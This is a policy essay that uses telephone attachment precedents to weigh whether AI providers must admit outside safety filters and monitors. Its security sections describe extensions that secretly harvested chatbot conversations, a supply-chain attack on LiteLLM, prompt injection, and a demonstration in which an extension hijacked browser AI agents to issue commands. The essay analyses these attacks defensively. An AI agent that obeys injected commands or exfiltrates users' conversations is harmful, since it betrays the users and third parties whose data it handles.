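1. Does the harm fall on anyone other than the person who chose the control? The Hush-A-Phone ruling turned on this in 1956.
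2. Has anyone shown the harm, or is it conjecture? In the Carterfone decision of 1968, the FCC gave no weight to a danger that nobody had shown to be substantial.
3. Would a published limit prevent it? The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1970 that limits could protect the telephone network, and Part 68 put them into practice.
4. Does the provider allow an equivalent of its own? The Carterfone decision called the tariff discriminatory because the telephone companies approved their own connecting equipment for the same use.

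The rulings never settled who had to prove what, so any allocation of the burden of proof is an inference from them. The provider should have to identify the harm and who would suffer it, and then produce evidence, but it should be able to do so before any harm occurs. The Academy's panel established the dangers of stray voltage by engineering analysis, and a laboratory demonstration that a filter can leak passwords should also count as evidence.

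The burden of proof then depends on the claim. A provider that wants a ban should explain why no limit would work. Once a limit exists, the maker of the control should prove that its product meets it, as telephone manufacturers did with their test results. An outsider who alleges unequal treatment should only have to point to the provider's own version of the control. The provider should then justify the difference, because it knows how both connections work.

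A harm that falls only on the user justifies a warning at most. If a harm reaches other people and a limit would prevent it, the provider may enforce that limit. A ban is justified only when the harm is serious and no limit would prevent it.

### Leaks through added software

The security claim has the best evidence. Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension, had six million users on Chrome alone. The security company Koi found that an update on July 9, 2025 had made the extension copy users' conversations with ten AI services, including ChatGPT and Claude. It inserted a script into the chatbot's page, passed the page's network traffic through its own code, and sent each prompt and reply to the publisher's servers. Users could stop this only by removing the extension.

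Koi found the same code in seven more extensions from the publisher, which is affiliated with a data broker. Together the extensions had just over eight million users, though some of them may never have used a chatbot. Koi sells software that detects such extensions, but it published enough technical detail for others to check its findings.

The case is awkward for supporters of outside filters because Urban VPN advertised "AI protection", a feature that warned people before they sent personal data to a chatbot. Turning the feature off did not stop the extension from copying conversations. The extension also carried Google's "Featured" badge, which requires a review by Google's staff. If they reviewed it before the July update, they examined a version that did not yet copy conversations.

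Microsoft also investigated browser extensions that imitated AI assistants and collected users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The extensions had been installed about 900,000 times, and Microsoft detected them in more than 20,000 organisations. Users could switch the collection off at first, but later updates switched it back on. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026) reported that an extension with about 100,000 users, which promised better prompts, had been taking conversations from nine AI services.

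Gateways can leak too. LiteLLM makes a widely used program for routing an organisation's requests to AI models. On March 24, 2026, someone published two versions of it with hidden code that stole passwords and API keys. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions were available for about 40 minutes, and the attackers probably got in through a security scanner that the company used when building its software. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports more than 2,500 affected organisations. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were not affected, because it accepted only preset versions of its components.

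These harms affect people who had no say in adding the control, such as a friend whose illness a teenager mentions in a chat or a client whose file an employee pastes in. A provider can therefore insist on limits to what a control collects, where it sends the data and how it updates.

But none of the leaking extensions needed an AI provider's permission, so refusing to connect safety companies doesn't prevent such leaks. Refusing may even make them more likely, because a family that cannot get a narrow, approved connection may install an extension that can read the whole page.

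### Hostile instructions to an agent

Added software can also insert commands that an agent follows. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that language models sometimes fail to distinguish a user's instructions from other text they read. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a command in that text, a technique called prompt injection. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, warn that a malicious web page can trick an agent into disclosing credentials. A compromised filter could do the same if it can add text to what the agent reads.

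An extension can also bypass the model and command the agent's software directly. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company Forever Security. The AI assistants in several browser products accept commands from one trusted web page. The researchers' extension took over that page and sent its own commands. It reached the built-in AI in five products and could direct the agent in four of them: Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In Google's Chrome, it could switch on the camera and microphone.

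The extension needed only two common permissions. A chatbot filter needs one of them, permission to change web pages, to hide a reply. These were demonstrations, not attacks anyone had seen in use, and Google and Microsoft have fixed the flaws in their browsers. The demonstrations are still stronger evidence than conjecture, because the method worked on products people were using.

The telephone network had a similar weakness, because speech and some control signals travelled over the same line. AT&T's tariff therefore forbade signals that lay entirely within a narrow band around one of the network's control tones. Nobody can list every sentence that might mislead a model, so rules for AI filters and monitors have to limit the form of the messages they send instead. A filter that can answer only "allow" or "block" cannot pass on a hostile instruction, and a monitor can receive a copy without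 sending anything back. A filter that rewrites text or explains its refusals to the agent needs much stricter checks.

### Whether a filter can weaken the provider's safeguards

A filter that only blocks the model's finished answers cannot release anything the provider would have withheld. One that changes messages on their way to the model is riskier. If a school's filter deletes any mention of suicide from a pupil's message before passing it on, the provider's classifier cannot detect the warning sign, so the pupil gets no crisis line and nobody alerts the parent. A filter could also remove a crisis number from the answer because the number appears beside a forbidden word.

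Gateways can also hide misuse from the provider. If 5,000 employees reach a model through one account, the provider may not notice that one of them is splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. The gateway can solve this by labeling each user's messages with a code that does not reveal the user's name.

The other problems have simple remedies as well. The provider can run its checks on the original message before the outside filter acts, and its published rules can prohibit filters from blocking crisis information. These risks follow from how the software works, but a provider that cites them to refuse a particular control should show that they arise with that control.

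### When the person who adds a control becomes responsible

AT&T feared that outside equipment would divide responsibility for faults. For high-risk AI systems, Article 25 of the EU's AI Act deals with a similar problem by moving the provider's legal duties to someone else in three situations. A deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
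- makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards; or
- changes the intended purpose of another system, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose the provider assessed.

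A monitor that only keeps a copy of a hiring tool's decisions would normally not qualify. A filter that hides some applicants from the recruiter might, because it could make the tool less accurate or less fair. A school that adds software to make an ordinary chatbot grade exams would change the chatbot's purpose and take on the provider's duties. A parent who filters a child's chatbot would not take on those duties, because the chatbot is not high-risk with or without the filter.

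When the duties move, the original provider must still cooperate with the new provider and supply the information and technical access the new provider can reasonably expect, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Responsibility is therefore a weak reason to ban every control. The definition also offers a way to reduce the uncertainty, because if a provider's assessment covers a published class of filters and off-switches, adding one of them is a change the provider has foreseen.

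Article 25 allocates regulatory duties and leaves most questions of compensation to other laws. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a recent American bill, would let people send agents of their choice to large online services. It also does not settle who bears the loss in an example from Davis Wright Tremaine, where an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" spends far more than the user expected.

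### Whether a monitor's logs could train a rival

The worry about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is technically plausible because a popular monitor would collect a great deal of suitable material. If it covered 100,000 teenagers who each had ten conversations a day (invented figures), it would copy a million conversations daily, about as many as *WildChat* gathered in total.

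The harm would fall mainly on the provider's business, however, and the telephone rulings distinguished lost revenue from damage to the service. Other people would be harmed if a rival's model repeated private details from the logs, or if it matched the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. A log of teenagers' homework questions would be of little use for reproducing those abilities.

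Contracts may not prevent copying. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, question whether terms that forbid competing models are meaningful, and note that people regularly violate them. A provider could reasonably ask for more than a promise, such as quick deletion of logs and an independent audit. It could also forbid any use of the logs for training. A filter that scores each message without keeping anything produces no logs that could be misused.

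Providers already let business customers record answers in bulk, so they would have to explain why similar contract terms would not be enough for a children's safety company.

### Where the telephone comparison fails

Unlike Bell, AI providers compete, and where customers can switch, there is less reason to force a provider to open its service. Competition helps businesses that can switch models quickly. It helps parents less, because the teenager chooses the chatbot and there may be no popular one that accepts outside filters. Ramzanali and Rajan also report that the three largest models hold 86% of the market for AI coding, and competition among so few companies may not produce much variety in their terms.

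Providers are also not common carriers and file no tariffs, so a court could not apply the four questions to OpenAI just because they seem sensible. But Congress can impose a limited duty without making AI companies common carriers. Warner's bill would require consumer services with more than 50 million American customers, including AI services, to file with the FTC their security and privacy standards for outside agents. The FTC would publish those standards, which would give outsiders a rule to challenge, although the rest of the provider's terms would remain private contracts.

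Software faces adversaries, which weakens the comparison with telephones more than any other difference. A telephone that passed its tests in 1980 stayed safe unless it broke or someone altered it. An extension can pass a review and then start stealing conversations after an update, and an attacker can study published limits to find what they omit. Regulators can reduce these risks by approving particular versions, restricting each control to the access it needs and allowing quick suspension. But a test shows only that a control resists the attacks the testers tried, so AI controls need closer supervision after approval than telephones did.

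Many AI harms are also harder to measure than voltage. No instrument can show how much a false alert damages a teenager's trust in a parent. But a tester can check which messages a control receives, how long it keeps them, where it sends them and how many requests it makes. Harms that testing cannot measure, such as secret surveillance, need separate rules on notice and consent, just as recorded calls needed a warning tone.

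### Three cases

Suppose a family wants an outside company to filter a fifteen-year-old's ChatGPT account more precisely than OpenAI's on-or-off setting allows. If the filter blocks too much, the harm falls on the teenager, and that is mainly a matter for the family. If the company leaks conversations, it also harms friends the teenager has mentioned. The browser extensions show that this danger is real. Limits could prevent most of this harm. The filter could delete each message after scoring it, return only "allow" or "block", and leave crisis information alone. OpenAI offers its own content filter, and it gives employers' suppliers far more access than this filter would have. Based on these four questions, OpenAI should permit the filter.

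A monitor that gives parents a full transcript would do worse, because the transcript itself exposes the teenager and their friends, no matter how securely the company handles it.

Anthropic's claim that outside clients on flat-rate subscriptions strain capacity concerns harm to other customers, but it is weak on the other three questions. Anthropic published no evidence of delays, usage limits could apply to any client, and Claude Code users could also run heavy automated tasks. A rule that depends on which client someone uses therefore fails the test, but that does not entitle anyone to unlimited use at a flat price.

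Warner's bill takes a similar approach to load. A platform could set reasonable thresholds for outside agents' requests and charge for use beyond them, as long as the fee was proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk. An agent's supplier could ask the FTC to review the fee. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. Here, such a rule would let Anthropic charge heavy users, but Anthropic would have to justify charging OpenCode's users more than Claude Code's for the same load.

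In the third case, a furniture maker wants to add an off-switch to an agent that it shares with a haulage company. The agent books deliveries, and both companies have given it access to their systems. If it stopped abruptly, the haulier's lorries could already be on their way to collect goods that nobody has packed. This would harm a company other than the one adding the switch, and a trial run could demonstrate the harm.

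Limiting the off-switch would prevent most of the damage. Either company could cancel the agent's access to that company's own systems at any time. Except in an emergency, a command to stop the agent entirely would wait for a safe point and alert the other company. The provider can already suspend the account, so it cannot argue that nobody should have that power. The haulier might have a better objection to the furniture maker's switch, and it should be able to present its own evidence rather than rely on the provider. If the agent were a high-risk system under the AI Act, each company might also have a duty to suspend its use, so their contract should not leave either of them without a way to stop it.

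### What registration would require

Warner's bill is the closest existing proposal to Part 68 for AI. He released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Under the draft, companies that offer agents would have to register with the FTC before connecting to a large platform. They could register by attesting that they met the rules, and the FTC or an independent certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days. The agent would have to protect the user's data, act in the user's interests and keep records of what it did. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) cites the Carterfone decision as a precedent for the bill's rules on access.

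Warner wrote the draft mainly for agents that shop and manage accounts, but some filters might qualify because it covers software that manages a user's "online interactions" and settings. The draft fits other attached controls poorly because it gives the right to appoint an agent to the "end user". It is unclear whether a parent could use that right on a teenager's account, or an employer on an employee's. The draft also requires people to register even if they run an agent only for themselves. Someone who writes a small filter for his own account should not have to deal with a federal agency first.

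A scheme for attached controls would need rules of its own. Nobody has proposed the version that follows, which borrows from Part 68 and Warner's draft. Large providers would publish an interface with a few functions. It would:

- send the control copies of messages from an account whose holder, or the holder's parent or employer, had authorised it;
- accept "allow" or "block" for a message or an agent's proposed action;
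- accept stricter settings, but not looser ones; and
- stop a session or a task.

The provider's own parental and workplace controls would use the same interface, so the provider would have a reason to keep it working. Anyone being monitored would be told what the control collects, except in cases such as very young children.

The published limits would cover how controls handle data and how much load they put on the service. For illustration, a filter might have to answer within half a second and delete each message within an hour, while a monitor could keep only the passages that triggered an alert. Sending a copy of a message takes far less computing than generating the answer, so load should rarely justify refusing a filter. The rules would also have to specify what happens if a control stops responding. A young child's chat could pause, while a hospital's agent could continue and alert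 staff.

An accredited laboratory would check that the control stayed within these limits and resisted known attacks. It would also measure how often the control missed dangerous messages and how often it blocked harmless ones, using the same test conversations for every product. Publishing both rates would help buyers without requiring a pass mark. To keep testing affordable, a maker could register the part that receives data separately, as telephone manufacturers registered protective circuits. The maker could then improve its classifier without a new application, but would need approval for any change to what the control collected.

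Warner's draft has useful rules for refusing access. A platform that rejected an agent on security grounds would have to give reasons to the agent's supplier and the FTC. The supplier would have a provisional 14 days to correct the problem and could appeal to the FTC. Platforms could also cut off agents that repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, and users could withdraw their consent.

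However, the platform could keep an agent out while its supplier corrected the problem, and the appeal clause sets no deadline. Harry Tuttle waited nearly seven years for the FCC to rule. For attached controls, a provider could suspend a version at once if it was causing, or about to cause, serious harm. For lesser faults, a control already in use could keep running during the correction period, and the regulator would have to decide an appeal within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days.

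Goodman notes that there are not yet reliable records of what an agent did and why, or the standards needed for revoking consent and protecting security. This is a bigger problem for a shopping agent, which has to judge what its user wants, than for a filter with two possible answers, so regulators could register simple filters first. Goodman also worries about the FTC's independence after the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss commissioners in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). She doubts that an agency under political pressure should decide who may register. Published technical limits and independent certification bodies would reduce the FTC's discretion. Warner would exclude any certification body that earned most of its revenue from one platform or one agent company.

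Registration would improve security mainly by giving families and employers a safer alternative to rogue browser extensions. It would not stop those extensions, because they can read a chatbot's page without using the official interface.

### Voluntary protocols and competition

Providers could open their services without a law. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a free standard that lets AI applications request data and actions from outside services. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss counted more than 5,000 services that supported it by July 2025 (*Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies*, 2025). By then, OpenAI and Google had said they would support it too. With a common standard like this, a safety company doesn't have to write a separate connection for every chatbot.

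But MCP was built to let AI applications call outside services. The application decides when to call a service and what to send it, so a filter connected this way might never receive the dangerous message. Moure and colleagues also warn that MCP reaches only what each company chooses to expose, and that companies can close their APIs at any time. They propose giving accredited developers a right of access to users' data at major platforms and AI providers, modelled on European rules that require banks to share account data with licensed companies. *Protocols and Power* (2025), by the same three researchers, notes that an American standard for sharing bank data developed through the market instead. Industry can evidently write a secure standard, but a safety company still needs the AI provider to adopt it.

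Riley (2025), in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data*, hopes that voluntary measures will make complicated regulation unnecessary. His organisation, the Data Transfer Initiative, wants AI services to let users move their personal data, to communicate through open protocols and to check the security of whoever receives the data. These security checks would be useful in any scheme. However, moving a conversation history to another company cannot block a message, because the messages in it have already been sent.

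Marro and Torr argue that companies will not be able to keep outsiders out, because an AI agent can use any website a person can. A parent's agent could then open the child's account and change its settings without a special interface. That may be technically possible, but the provider can still ban the account. The agent would also need full access to the account, which is much more than a filter needs.

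Leaving the matter to competition has worked fairly well for businesses. Large customers get logs and compliance APIs, and programmers can choose between clients with different controls. Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, is more pessimistic about consumers, arguing that markets have amplified the power of those who design the technology. The record on children's use of chatbots supports him so far. OpenAI took almost three years to add parental controls, and it still offers no way for an outside safety company to connect. Congress could reasonably begin with registration for large consumer chatbots and let business customers negotiate their own terms, unless providers start closing the APIs and hooks that those customers use now.
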